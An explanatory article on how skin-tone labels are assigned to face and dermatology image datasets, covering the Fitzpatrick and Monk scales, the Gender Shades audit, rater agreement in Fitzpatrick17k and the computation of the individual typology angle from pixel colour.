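# Skin-tone labels in face and medical image datasets: how they are assigned and what imbalances they reveal

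## What a skin-tone label is and why datasets need one

A skin-tone label records how light or dark the skin in a photograph is. Researchers use these labels to find out whether image-analysis software, such as a program that recognises faces or detects cancerous moles, works as well for people with dark skin as for people with light skin. They run the software on photographs with known answers, group the photographs by skin tone and compare the share of right answers in each group. Without the labels they cannot make this comparison, and an overall accuracy of 95 percent could hide mistakes made almost entirely on photographs of dark skin.

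*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) uses skin cancer as an example of why datasets need skin-tone labels. Other researchers had trained software to detect melanoma from images as accurately as experts, but nobody could work out its accuracy for patients with different skin types without test images labelled for skin characteristics. Most publishers of face photographs and clinical images did not record skin tone, so other researchers add it afterwards, either by asking people to rate the images or by computing a category from pixel colour. According to *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2024), the skin-tone information in datasets is frequently a human rating used in place of a measurement of the skin.

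Four image collections recur in this research. CelebA holds 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. Each photograph has 40 yes/no attributes, including "Male", "Young" and "Pale Skin", but no skin-tone scale. A "no" for "Pale Skin" covers everything from olive to very dark skin. Fitzpatrick17k contains nearly 17,000 clinical photographs from two online dermatology atlases, with skin-type labels that human raters assigned from the pictures. The ISIC collections, from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, consist mainly of dermoscopic images, which are close-ups of skin lesions taken through a magnifying instrument with special lighting. Diverse Dermatology Images is far smaller, with 656 photographs, but biopsies confirmed its diagnoses, and Stanford researchers chose the cases to allow a comparison of light and dark skin.

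### The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales

The most common skin-tone labels come from a medical scale that classifies how skin reacts to sunlight and was not intended as a colour chart. In 1975 the Harvard dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick needed a way to choose the first dose of ultraviolet light for patients with psoriasis. Doctors had been using hair and eye colour, and some patients had severe reactions. Sommers, Fargo and colleagues (2019) recount in *Are the Fitzpatrick Skin Phototypes Valid for Cancer Risk Assessment* that Fitzpatrick instead used people's own reports of how their skin responded to 45 to 60 minutes of midday summer sun in Boston. Type I skin burned easily and peeled, Type IV skin showed no burn a day later and a good tan after a week, and Types II and III lay in between.

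The Fitzpatrick scale's original four types were for white patients. *Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies* (Vasudevan, Vogt and colleagues, 2024), a review by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, quotes the original purpose as classifying "persons with white skin". Fitzpatrick added type V for brown skin and type VI for black skin only in the second half of the 1980s. Types I to IV depend on how the skin reacts to sun, whereas types V and VI depend on pigmentation or ethnic origin, as *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity* explains. The scale also has no official set of colours, so raters have no agreed swatch to compare with a face.

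Sommers and colleagues collected data that can be used to check how well the scale ranks skin from light to dark. They read six descriptions to 446 women in Philadelphia and San Juan, asked each to pick her own, and then measured the skin of the inner upper arm, which gets little sun. The last column below gives lightness as L*, the light-dark axis of the CIELAB colour space, where 0 is black and 100 is white.

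| Type | Description | Women choosing it | Average L* (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Very fair; always burns, never tans | 21 | 68.0 (2.5) |
| II | Fair; burns easily | 54 | 65.1 (6.0) |
| III | Fair; sometimes burns | 143 | 60.3 (8.5) |
| IV | Beige-olive; burns minimally | 54 | 57.3 (10.1) |
| V | Moderate brown; rarely burns | 36 | 51.1 (8.6) |
| VI | Dark brown or black; never burns | 138 | 42.8 (5.8) |

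Average lightness falls steadily from type to type, so the ranking is not arbitrary, but the types overlap a great deal. The standard deviation within type IV is larger than the difference between the averages of types III and V. The scale works worst for the Black and Black Hispanic women, the group for whom its accuracy matters most in a test for bias. Lightness accounted for about 60 percent of the variance in type across all the women but only about 5 percent in this group, 71 percent of whom had chosen type VI.

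None of this has replaced the Fitzpatrick scale. Monk and Eyee (2024), in *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?*, still described it as the industry standard for skin tone in machine learning. In dermatology, Garg and McMichael (2026), in *Limitations of Fitzpatrick Skin Type as a Proxy for Skin Color*, complain that doctors and researchers still use it as a substitute for both colour and race, and that types IV to VI group very different people together.

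The main alternative is the Monk Skin Tone scale, by the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk. It has ten colour swatches, from very light to very dark, and involves no questions about sunburn. Google licensed the scale and released it for anyone to use in May 2022, as Axios reported in *Google adopts more inclusive skin tone model* (2022). The colours come from fieldwork in the United States and Brazil, software that generates faces for psychology experiments, and world maps of sunlight and skin tone, according to Monk's slides in *Skin Tone and Medical Devices*. Each swatch has fixed coordinates in standard colour spaces, which the Fitzpatrick types lack.

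The Monk scale's ten shades are a compromise between representing more people and keeping ratings reliable. Google's *A closer look at the research* describes rating photographs on a 40-shade scale as almost impossible to do reliably. Monk, Google researchers and others surveyed 2,214 people in the United States, who found the Monk scale more inclusive than the Fitzpatrick scale and about as inclusive as a 40-shade make-up palette. This is evidence that people can find their own skin tone on the scale, but it doesn't show that raters will pick the right swatch for a photograph, and raters do disagree.

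### Skin colour, apparent skin tone and race

Skin colour varies even within one person. Vasudevan and colleagues distinguish the colour of unexposed skin from its colour after sun exposure, and a tan can shift someone along any light-to-dark scale. In a photograph, lighting, camera and pose also affect how the skin looks. A rater or computer program can therefore judge only apparent skin tone, which is how light or dark the skin looks in that picture.

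A person's skin colour in a photograph can differ greatly from their actual skin colour. In *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) measured the cheeks of 345 people with a colormeter, a hand-held instrument that supplies its own light. They compared the readings with photographs of the same people, taken in one facility under standard office lighting but with various cameras and on various days. The lightness of a single person's face ranged over an average of 38 or 39 units of L* across photographs, while the average difference between the Black and the White participants was 13 units. Lightness in these photographs correlated only weakly with the colormeter reading (0.45, where 1 would be perfect agreement). When the researchers used photographs taken with one camera on one day and corrected them against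 a grey background, the correlation rose to 0.92. Photographs can therefore give a good estimate of skin colour, but under conditions that no collection of celebrity pictures from the web will meet.

For the same reason, Howard and colleagues object to calling a rating from a photograph a "Fitzpatrick skin type." A doctor determines the type by questioning or examining the person. A rater with only a photograph can do neither, and instead places the image on a six-step light-to-dark scale that uses Fitzpatrick's numbers.

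Whether a label should record apparent skin tone or actual skin colour depends on its purpose. Apparent skin tone is needed to test whether software fails on images in which skin looks dark, while testing whether it fails dark-skinned people requires something closer to their actual colour. Raters also differ in what they try to judge. In a pilot for *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023), photographers judged the skin in the picture while allowing for the lighting, whereas dermatologists tended to estimate the colour of skin hidden under the clothes.

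Neither scale measures race. Buolamwini and Gebru preferred skin type to race for testing image software because people who identify as Black in the United States have many different skin tones, and because racial categories differ between countries and change over time. Skin tone also has its own social effects. In his slides, Monk gives the gap in schooling as 10.2 months between Black and White Americans aged 25 to 44, and 15.4 months between light-skinned and dark-skinned people.

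Researchers often conflate skin tone with race. *Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) reviewed 50 computer-vision papers that used skin-tone labels and found that a significant number did so. Doctors also conflate them when they assign non-white patients to Fitzpatrick types IV to VI based on ethnicity, a practice that Vasudevan and colleagues describe as unreliable. In the sample that Howard and colleagues studied, self-reported race predicted measured skin lightness better than self-reported Fitzpatrick type did, explaining 72 percent of the variance against 48 percent. This suggests a weakness in the Fitzpatrick scale, but it doesn't make race a good substitute. The sample contained only Black and White participants, whose skin differs considerably on average, and race can't distinguish a lighter-skinned Black person from a darker-skinned one.

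Poor skin-tone labels can also lead an analyst to attribute differences in performance to the wrong factor. Howard and colleagues simulated face-recognition scores that depended on gender, age and measured skin lightness, but not on race. They then fitted statistical models to the scores 1,000 times, using a standard selection rule to choose which factors to keep. With the colormeter readings, race was kept in 16.5 percent of the models. With lightness taken from the uncorrected photographs, race was kept in 99.6 percent and lightness in only 29.2 percent. Noise in the photographs had obscured the effect of lightness, so race, which correlates with skin colour, appeared to explain the scores instead.

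### Measuring differences between groups

Suppose a program has to tell men from women in 100 photographs. It is right on 39 of 40 lighter-skinned men, 37 of 40 lighter-skinned women, 9 of 10 darker-skinned men and 6 of 10 darker-skinned women. Its overall accuracy is 91 percent.

A subgroup is the set of images that share one value of an attribute, or one combination of values. The program is right 95 percent of the time on the subgroup of 80 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 75 percent of the time on the subgroup of 20 photographs of darker-skinned people. The subgroup gap is the difference in a performance measure between two subgroups, which is 20 percentage points here. An intersectional subgroup is defined by two or more attributes at once, such as the ten darker-skinned women. The program's accuracy for them is 60 percent. This is its worst-group accuracy, the lowest among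 the four combinations.

Worst-group accuracy depends on how finely the data is divided. If the images were grouped by skin tone alone, it would have been 75 percent. Finer divisions reveal failures that coarser ones average away, but they leave fewer images in each group. In a group of ten photographs, one mistake changes the accuracy by ten percentage points.

### Gender Shades

Comparisons of this kind entered computer vision largely through *Gender Shades*. Howard and colleagues identify it as the first evaluation of an algorithm to use Fitzpatrick types as a stand-in for lighter and darker skin, and many later evaluations did the same.

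Buolamwini and Gebru started by labelling two existing test sets. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of IJB-A, a US government set of public figures, and 86.2 percent of Adience, a set for testing gender and age classification. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4 percent of IJB-A and 7.4 percent of Adience. Researchers could learn little about darker-skinned women from such sets, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked countries with many women in parliament and with populations towards opposite ends of the skin-tone range.

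Three annotators labelled the portraits, and a dermatologist gave the definitive Fitzpatrick types. Buolamwini and Gebru then merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker", because they expected some labels from photographs to be one type off. Such an error changes the merged label only when it is between types III and IV. Dividing the portraits by gender as well gave four groups of roughly similar size, from 21.3 percent (darker women) to 30.3 percent (lighter men).

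In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the percentage of each group that the software misclassified.

| System | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
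| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

These results are for products from 2017 and don't show how the same companies' current products perform. The study was influential because it found that darker women, about a fifth of the benchmark, accounted for more than 60 percent of each system's mistakes, even though the overall error rates look tolerable. The Face++ row is the best argument for intersectional subgroups, which combine skin tone and gender. That system did about as well on darker men as on lighter men, and nearly all its errors on darker faces were on women. Its error rates by skin tone alone, 16.5 percent for darker faces and 4.7 percent for lighter ones, would suggest a general difficulty with dark skin.

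Picture quality does not seem to account for the gaps. The European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose 437 portraits were of good, consistent quality and included both lighter and darker members. Microsoft's system still misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker women there and nobody else.

The companies may well have trained their systems on too few darker-skinned women, but *Gender Shades* could not establish this because the companies did not disclose their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru cautioned that darker skin might not be the whole cause of the accuracy gap, because it may go together with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were scarce in the training data. Default camera settings, which often favour lighter skin, are another possible cause, although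 the South African portraits are evidence against this. To isolate the effect of imbalance, one would have to train the same model on different mixtures of faces, change nothing else, and see whether the gap narrowed or widened, which an outsider testing finished commercial products cannot do.

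## Skin-tone labels from human raters

Researchers usually judge automated skin-tone labels by comparing them with human ratings, so they need to know how far they can trust those ratings. The raters may be dermatologists, photographers, members of the research team or a "crowd" of many people, mostly untrained, who label images online for pay or prizes. Each rater looks at an image, often beside colour swatches or sample photographs, and picks a step on a scale. The researchers then combine several ratings into one label by taking the average, the median or the most common answer.

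Many researchers say little about how their raters labelled skin tone. Of the 50 computer-vision papers that Barrett and colleagues reviewed, only nine described the rating process in detail, analysed the uncertainty of the ratings and reported the resulting distribution of skin tones.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two people rate ten photographs on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale. They choose the same type for five photographs, neighbouring types for four, and types three steps apart for one. Their exact agreement, the share of photographs with identical ratings, is 50 percent. Their off-by-one accuracy, which also counts ratings one step apart, is 90 percent.

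Off-by-one accuracy is a lenient measure. Two people who picked types at random would land within one step of each other 44 percent of the time, and if they picked only between types II and III, they would do so 100 percent of the time.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement using the formula alpha = 1 − D<sub>o</sub>/D<sub>e</sub>, where D<sub>o</sub> is the average disagreement between ratings of the same photograph and D<sub>e</sub> is the average disagreement between any two ratings drawn at random from the whole set. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random rating. On a light-to-dark scale, large disagreements should count for more than small ones, which can be done by squaring the number of steps between ratings. In the example, D<sub>o</sub> is then (4 × 1 + 1 × 9)/10 = 1.3. If D<sub>e</sub> is 4.5, which is typical when the ratings cover all six types,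 alpha is 0.71.

Researchers also use Cohen's kappa, which applies the same correction for chance to a pair of raters. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the photographs rather than between the raters. The Pearson correlation shows only whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so two raters could have a perfect correlation of 1 even if one rated every photograph one type lighter than the other. All of these measure consistency, so they can be high even when the ratings are wrong.

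### The labels in Fitzpatrick17k

The two dermatology atlases behind Fitzpatrick17k gave a diagnosis for each picture but no skin type. In 2021, Groh, Harris and colleagues added skin-type labels to all 16,577 images, as they describe in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*. A dermatologist first labelled 312 images, which Scale AI, a data-labelling company, used to measure its raters' accuracy. Two to five raters then judged each image, depending on how soon their agreement passed a threshold that took their past accuracy into account. This produced 72,277 ratings, a little over four per image. The raters could not identify a skin type in 565 images, which are labelled "unknown".

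The table compares the raters with the dermatologist on the reference set.

| Dermatologist's label | Images | Exact match | Within one type |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10 | 49% | 79% |
| II | 100 | 38% | 84% |
| III | 98 | 25% | 71% |
| IV | 47 | 26% | 71% |
| V | 44 | 34% | 85% |
| VI | 13 | 59% | 83% |

These percentages must describe individual ratings, not the combined labels, because ten images with one label each could not give 49 percent. Averaged over all the images, the raters matched the dermatologist about 33 percent of the time and came within one type about 78 percent of the time. Answering "type III" for every image would have scored 31 and 79 percent. The raters were clearly not guessing, since they came within one type on more than 80 percent of the type V and VI images, where "type III" is always at least two types off. But when most images are in the middle of the scale,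 coming within one type often is weak evidence of skill.

### Experts, crowds and an algorithm

A comparison with one dermatologist also can't show how much of the mismatch comes from the dermatologist. In *Towards Transparency in Dermatology Image Datasets with Skin Tone Annotations*, Groh, Harris and colleagues (2022) therefore asked three dermatologists to label 320 textbook images independently. They compared these labels with labels from two crowds, one from Scale AI and one from Centaur Labs, and from an algorithm. The algorithm computes the individual typology angle (ITA), a measure of skin colour based on the lightness and yellowness of the pixels, and converts it to a Fitzpatrick type.

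Centaur Labs had stricter rules than Scale AI. Its raters had to match the reference labels on at least 40 percent of 25 images before their votes counted, and had to stay above 40 percent on their latest 50. An image received its label when one type led every other by three votes, or by majority after 20 votes.

The table gives the range of results across the three dermatologists.

| Compared with a dermatologist | Exact match | Within one type | Correlation |
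|---|---|---|---|
| Another dermatologist | 50–55% | 92–94% | 0.84–0.86 |
| Scale AI crowd | 48–58% | 91–94% | 0.86–0.88 |
| Centaur Labs crowd | 38–43% | 79–88% | 0.83–0.88 |
| ITA algorithm | 27–40% | 69–76% | 0.52–0.57 |

Dermatologists agreed on the skin type for only about half the images. Groh and colleagues concluded from the correlations that crowds can label large datasets about as reliably as experts, but that the algorithm can't. The result for the algorithm is convincing because it did much worse even though they had chosen its cut-off angles to fit the experts' labels as closely as possible.

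For the crowd result, Scale AI collected between 378 and 1,094 votes for each textbook image, compared with about four for a typical image in Fitzpatrick17k. When Groh and colleagues drew small random samples from these votes, the crowd's correlation with one dermatologist rose from 0.74 with three votes per image to 0.84 with twelve, and levelled off near 0.88. The labels in Fitzpatrick17k are therefore probably less reliable than the table suggests, although Scale AI's checks on its raters may have partly compensated for the smaller number of votes.

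Correlation also doesn't capture a consistent shift between the two crowds' labels. Centaur Labs relabelled all of Fitzpatrick17k, using 265,279 qualified votes. Of the roughly 15,200 images that both crowds could rate, 48 percent received the same final label from both, and 9 percent received labels more than one type apart. Centaur's crowd put 5,486 of these images in type I, the lightest type, almost twice as many as the 2,808 that Scale AI's crowd put there.

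Groh and colleagues then had the three dermatologists label 140 images from Fitzpatrick17k. On half of these images, the crowds' labels were within one type of each other, and they correlated with the experts' labels (0.86 to 0.89) as well as the experts' labels did with one another (0.83 to 0.87). On the other half, where the crowds' labels differed by more than one type, the correlations fell to between 0.59 and 0.66 among experts and between 0.32 and 0.63 for crowds with experts. Disagreement between crowds is thus a useful sign that an image is hard to label. If only the images with this larger disagreement were sent to experts, they would have 1,365 to review.

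Experts' labels can be disputed too. Crowd workers flagged 12 of the textbook images because they were sure the first dermatologist's label was wrong. For five of these, the second dermatologist and both crowds agreed that the label was off by one type. For six others, the second dermatologist agreed with the first, but both crowds disagreed with them.

### The claim of 30 percent label noise

Carrión and Norouzi (2026), in *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification*, write that Fitzpatrick17k has more than 30 percent label noise from non-expert annotations, citing *Checklist for Evaluation of Image-Based Artificial Intelligence Reports in Dermatology* (Daneshjou, Barata and colleagues, 2021). The checklist covers what researchers should report, including which skin-tone scale they used and whether they applied it in person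 or to a photograph. It doesn't contain the 30 percent figure or mention Fitzpatrick17k.

The 30 percent figure most likely comes from a check of the dataset's diagnoses, which came from the atlases and not from Scale AI's raters. If so, it has nothing to do with skin tone. When Groh and colleagues released Fitzpatrick17k, they had a dermatologist examine 504 randomly chosen images, and 69.0 percent clearly showed the disease named in the label. Most of the remaining 31 percent had uncertain diagnoses. In 19.2 percent of all images the disease was possible but would need further tests, and another 6.3 percent resembled it without being clearly diagnostic. Only 3.4 percent had the wrong diagnosis, and 2.0 percent fell under "other".

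The error rate of the skin-type labels depends on whether a difference of one type counts as an error. Scale AI's combined label differed from the first dermatologist's on 52 percent of the textbook images, but by more than one type on only 6 percent. A second dermatologist's labels would have differed from the first's at similar rates by either standard.

### Raters in different countries

One step on the ten-step Monk scale is a smaller difference in skin tone than one step on the Fitzpatrick scale. Schumann and colleagues tested how well people use the Monk scale by photographing 19 people, whose skin tones covered the whole scale, in various poses and lighting. Monk, a co-author, approved the reference label for each person. The test therefore shows whether others use the scale as he intended, not whether they judge measured skin colour correctly.

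Five photographers in India and five in the United States rated a well-lit and a badly lit picture of each person. The median rating was within one step of Monk's for 88.9 percent of the images among the photographers in India and 83.4 percent among those in the United States. The two groups differed significantly on three images. For Subject 14, the photographers in India mostly chose shades 3 to 5, and those in the United States mostly chose 5 to 7. With dozens of images and only ten photographers, a few such differences could arise by chance.

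A larger test confirmed that ratings vary with the rater's region. Five trained crowd workers in each of India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana rated every image. Ratings were very consistent within each country, with intraclass correlations of 0.86 to 0.94, but differed between countries by more than chance would explain. The median of all 25 ratings was still within one step of Monk's label for 18 of the 19 people. Consistency was about as high (0.875 to 0.91) for 86,809 faces in Open Images, a collection of ordinary web photographs, though these had no reference label to check against.

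Schumann and colleagues used the Spearman-Brown formula to work out how many raters a dataset needs. If a single rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). For example, if r is 0.6, five raters give a reliability of 0.88 and ten give 0.94. Schumann and colleagues recommend five raters, one in each of five regions, for good pictures, and ten, two in each region, for pictures that are difficult or of unknown quality. The usual number had been three raters per image.

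The spread of raters across regions is as important as their number. Averaging cancels random errors, but if ten raters from one country all tend to see skin as lighter than it is, their average label will be stable and too light. Schumann and colleagues also suggest hiring raters from the region where the software will be used, though they didn't test whether this gives better labels.

### Faces and the order of the scale

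Raters' answers also depend on what the researchers show them. Barrett and colleagues asked 165 people in the United States to rate either portraits or pictures from Fitzpatrick17k that showed diseased skin with little or no face. Each person used either the Fitzpatrick or the Monk scale, ordered from light to dark or from dark to light. They marked a lower and an upper limit for the skin tone instead of choosing one step. The width of this range shows how uncertain a person is, and the spread of the limits across people shows how much they disagree.

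People agreed more about portraits than about patches of skin. Neither the choice of scale nor its order significantly affected agreement. But individuals generally gave narrower ranges, indicating less uncertainty, when the scale ran from dark to light, except when they used the Fitzpatrick scale on pictures of skin disease. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar order made people think harder, or that their mostly light-skinned participants found it easier to set the first limit when they started from the dark end. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

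Raters agree more on faces, but their labels aren't necessarily more accurate. A face shows a rater more skin and more clues about the lighting, but the rater can also guess the person's race from it. Cook, Howard and colleagues found that the race of both the rater and the person in the picture affected ratings even when measured skin lightness was the same. Two raters may therefore agree because they share a belief about how dark a Black man's skin should be, even if their label is wrong.

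Disagreement among raters complicates the comparison of human and automated ratings in *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments*, by Krishnapriya, Pangelinan and colleagues. In the 2022 study, six people rated 1,871 police-style photographs of African-American men on a six-step scale. Although software had corrected the colours against a grey background and the raters could refer to sample faces for every step, all six agreed on only 2.5 percent of the photographs. The highest and lowest ratings were at most one step apart for 51.6 percent of the photographs, and three or more steps apart for over a tenth.

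An ITA program came within one step of the average human rating on 73.7 percent of the photographs. Krishnapriya and colleagues conclude that the program agrees with people as well as people agree with each other, but the two percentages are not comparable, because the gap between the highest and lowest of six ratings is usually larger than the gap between two of them picked at random. The human ratings also clustered around 5.2, with a standard deviation of 0.65, so rating every photograph "5" would have come within one step of the average on more than nine in ten.

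The program gave the men an average rating of 4.2, a full step lighter than people did. In some photographs where the program's and people's ratings were four steps apart, bright light fell on the forehead, nose and cheeks. The program averaged all the facial skin pixels, including the highlights, whereas people could look at the shaded jaw and neck and allow for the light. People may also have rated the men darker because they could see that the men were Black. Without a measurement of the men's skin, nobody can tell how much each explanation contributes to the difference.

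### Comparing the scales on patients

Weir, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, compared skin-tone labels assigned in the clinic with labels assigned from photographs of the same patients. Between March 2023 and November 2024, they recruited 64 patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, with 10 to 12 in each Fitzpatrick type. The study covered 1,329 spots: 644 skin lesions and 685 areas of lesion-free skin at 11 standard places from the forehead to the sole of the foot.

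Each patient's dermatologist assigned a Fitzpatrick type from the patient's account of how they would burn and tan after an hour outdoors without sunscreen. Two raters then independently matched each spot to the Monk scale and to the Pantone SkinTone Guide, a set of 138 swatches that vary in depth and undertone. For 47 of the patients, the researchers also took three colormeter readings at each lesion-free site as the reference measurement.

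The colormeter's repeated readings were almost identical, with an intraclass correlation of 0.98. The two raters agreed well on the Monk scale, with a kappa of 0.75 overall and 0.80 on the abdomen, forearm and inner upper arm. On the Pantone guide, kappa was only 0.45 for depth and 0.37 for undertone, probably because the guide has many similar swatches. Only one dermatologist assigned each Fitzpatrick type, so the study has no measure of rater agreement for that scale.

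Weir and colleagues next asked whether spots with the same label had similar measured colours. They plotted each spot by lightness and yellowness and calculated the Davies-Bouldin index, which compares the spread of colours within a category with the distance to the most similar category. Lower values mean tighter, better-separated categories. The index was 2.70 for the Monk scale, 7.59 for Pantone and 10.59 for Fitzpatrick. But even the Monk categories overlapped heavily. All three scales scored close to 0 on the silhouette index, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when spots lie closer to their own category than to any other.

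The comparison puts the Fitzpatrick scale at a disadvantage because each patient had a single Fitzpatrick type for the whole body. A pale abdomen and a tanned forearm received the same type, while the raters could give them different Monk shades. Labelling each spot separately explains part of the Monk scale's lead, but it is a real advantage for a dataset of close-up pictures, where the relevant colour is that of the photographed spot.

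Labels assigned from photographs were less reliable than those assigned in person. At least four weeks after the clinic visit, one of the raters applied the Monk scale again to the same patients, using whole-body photographs. Agreement with that rater's in-person labels was 0.61 for photographs taken in ordinary white light and 0.66 for those taken through polarising filters, which reduce glare. On average, the rater judged skin to be 0.7 of a step lighter in the white-light photographs than in person, and 0.15 of a step darker in the filtered ones. A change of lighting can therefore shift the labels in a whole dataset in one direction, and adding more raters would not correct this.

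Crowds labelled the dermoscopic images using a phone app from Centaur Labs that awards prizes for accuracy. The 1,327 raters, who included many medical students but only 20 senior physicians, gave 65,024 qualifying ratings of 2,404 images. The combined label matched the dermatologist's Fitzpatrick type 55.8 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.66. Accuracy was highest for type VI (79.6 percent) and type I (74.2 percent) and lowest for type IV (36.1 percent). The raters of Fitzpatrick17k also did best at the two ends of the scale, where each type has only one neighbouring type to be confused with. Automated labels did far worse on dermoscopic images. ITA values computed from the pixels had an intraclass correlation of 0.00 to 0.19 with the colormeter measurements.

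Weir and colleagues also tested whether the choice of scale affects what an audit finds. They ran ADAE, a melanoma classifier that won an international competition in 2020, on 587 lesions that doctors had considered harmless. A higher score means a higher estimated likelihood of melanoma, so high scores on these lesions suggest false alarms. Scores were similar across most skin tones but differed for Fitzpatrick type VI and Monk shades 8 and 9. They differed more clearly between distant Monk shades than between distant Fitzpatrick types.

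This suggests that the Monk scale can reveal differences that the Fitzpatrick scale misses, but the evidence is limited. Only 27 lesions had shade 8, 11 had shade 9 and none had shade 10. The test also included no cancers, so it can't show whether the program misses more melanomas on dark skin. Weir and colleagues recommend recording skin tone when the picture is taken. This is good advice for new collections, but it doesn't help with the archives that most researchers use.

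### What a correct label can mean

Dermatologists disagree with one another's skin-tone labels about half the time, so a single dermatologist's label is a weak standard for correctness. A colormeter is a firmer standard for actual skin colour, but researchers can't use one on an old photograph. For apparent skin tone, the most workable standard is the label that a large and varied group of trained raters would settle on under stated conditions. A one-step difference from that label is normal among careful raters, but a three-step difference probably reflects a mistake or a misleading picture.

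One-step differences still matter when they cross the line between two groups, such as the one that Buolamwini and Gebru drew between types III and IV. Two dermatologists put about 12 percent of the textbook images that Groh and colleagues used on opposite sides of that line. An analyst can check whether this disagreement affects a result by calculating the subgroup gap with each rater's labels, and again without the disputed images. This is possible only if the dataset's publishers release the individual votes along with the final label.

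## Computing a skin-tone category from pixel colour

Rating every photograph in CelebA five times would take more than a million ratings, so researchers often use a program to label collections of that size. The program usually computes the individual typology angle (ITA) and uses a table to convert it to a skin-tone category. This is cheap, and Pangelinan, Merino and colleagues point out in *The CHROMA-FIT Dataset* that the program, unlike human raters, always gives the same photograph the same value. However, it can give very different values to different photographs of the same person.

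### From pixels to an angle

The program first selects which pixels to measure. On a face it might use small patches of cheek, and on a picture of a skin lesion it has to leave out the lesion.

An image file stores each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue from 0 to 255. Equal steps in these numbers don't look equally large to people, so the program converts them to CIELAB, which the International Commission on Illumination introduced in 1976 to approximate human colour perception. CIELAB has a lightness axis, L*, and two colour axes, a*, which runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and b*, which runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). Skin normally has positive values of both a* and b*.

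Take a light-brown pixel with red 179, green 135 and blue 114. The program divides each number by 255 and undoes the brightness curve of sRGB, the standard colour format for images, by computing ((c + 0.055)/1.055)<sup>2.4</sup>. The results, 0.451, 0.242 and 0.168, stand for amounts of light. Weighted sums of them give three values, X, Y and Z, which the program scales so that white has a value of 1 for each. Y, the brightness, is 0.2126 × 0.451 + 0.7152 × 0.242 + 0.0722 × 0.168 = 0.281. X is 0.319, and Z, which depends mostly on the blue light, is 0.181. For all but very dark colours, the CIELAB values are then:

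- L* = 116 × ∛Y − 16, or about 60
- a* = 500 × (∛X − ∛Y), or about 14
- b* = 200 × (∛Y − ∛Z), or about 18

This conversion treats equal amounts of red, green and blue as neutral under D65, a standardised daylight. Howard and colleagues made this assumption for their photographs. So did Schneider, Menezes and colleagues (2026) in *True to Tone?*, a study of how faithfully software copies skin colour from portraits to computer-generated characters. The conversion doesn't account for bluish room light or a camera's poor correction of it, so any tint in the photograph affects a* and b*.

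The program then averages the values over the skin pixels and computes the angle:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50)/b*) × 180/π

The factor 180/π converts radians to degrees. If the averages are L* = 60 and b* = 18, the fraction is 10/18 and ITA is about 29°. On a chart with b* on the horizontal axis and L* on the vertical axis, ITA is the angle between the horizontal and a line from the point b* = 0, L* = 50 to the skin colour. A higher angle means lighter skin. The angle is zero at L* = 50 and negative below that.

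Researchers combine pixel values in different ways. Howard and colleagues averaged the red, green and blue values, then converted the result to CIELAB. Kinyanjui, Odonga and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets*, converted first and dropped L* and b* values more than one standard deviation from the mean. Others take the median.

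These choices can change the label. Suppose a fifth of the pixels are shiny highlights with L* = 85 and b* = 5, and the rest have L* = 50 and b* = 20. Averaging L* and b* first gives an ITA of 22°, averaging each pixel's angle gives 16°, and taking the medians gives 0°. Kalb, Kushibar and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification*, compared published ways of estimating ITA and found that they did not always classify the same images as dark.

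### Two sets of categories

Chardon, Cretois and Hourseau introduced ITA in 1991 to describe how skin tans. According to *A colorimetric comparison of sunless with natural skin tan*, they used five categories, from "very light" to "brown", and charted the range of skin colours in a large White sample. Dermatologists now usually use a version with a sixth category, "dark", for angles below −30°.

In *Is Fairness Only Metric Deep?*, Dullerud, Roth and colleagues (2022) used different cutoffs to label CelebA. They took the cutoffs from earlier work by Cheng and colleagues on a high-resolution version of the dataset, and assigned a Fitzpatrick type to each range.

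| ITA, dermatological bins | Category | ITA, CelebA bins | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55° and above | Very light | 50° and above | I, extremely light |
| 41° to 55° | Light | 40° to 50° | II, very light |
| 28° to 41° | Intermediate | 30° to 40° | III, light / somewhat light |
| 10° to 28° | Tan | 20° to 30° | IV, dark / somewhat dark |
| −30° to 10° | Brown | 10° to 20° | V, very dark |
| Below −30° | Dark | Below 10° | VI, extremely dark |

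The example of 29° is "intermediate" in the dermatological bins and "dark / somewhat dark" in the CelebA bins. The disagreement is larger at lower angles. Skin at 15° is "tan" in the dermatological scheme and "very dark" in the CelebA scheme. The four middle categories cover 85 degrees in the dermatological scheme but only 40 degrees in the CelebA scheme, whose type VI includes everything that dermatologists would call brown or dark.

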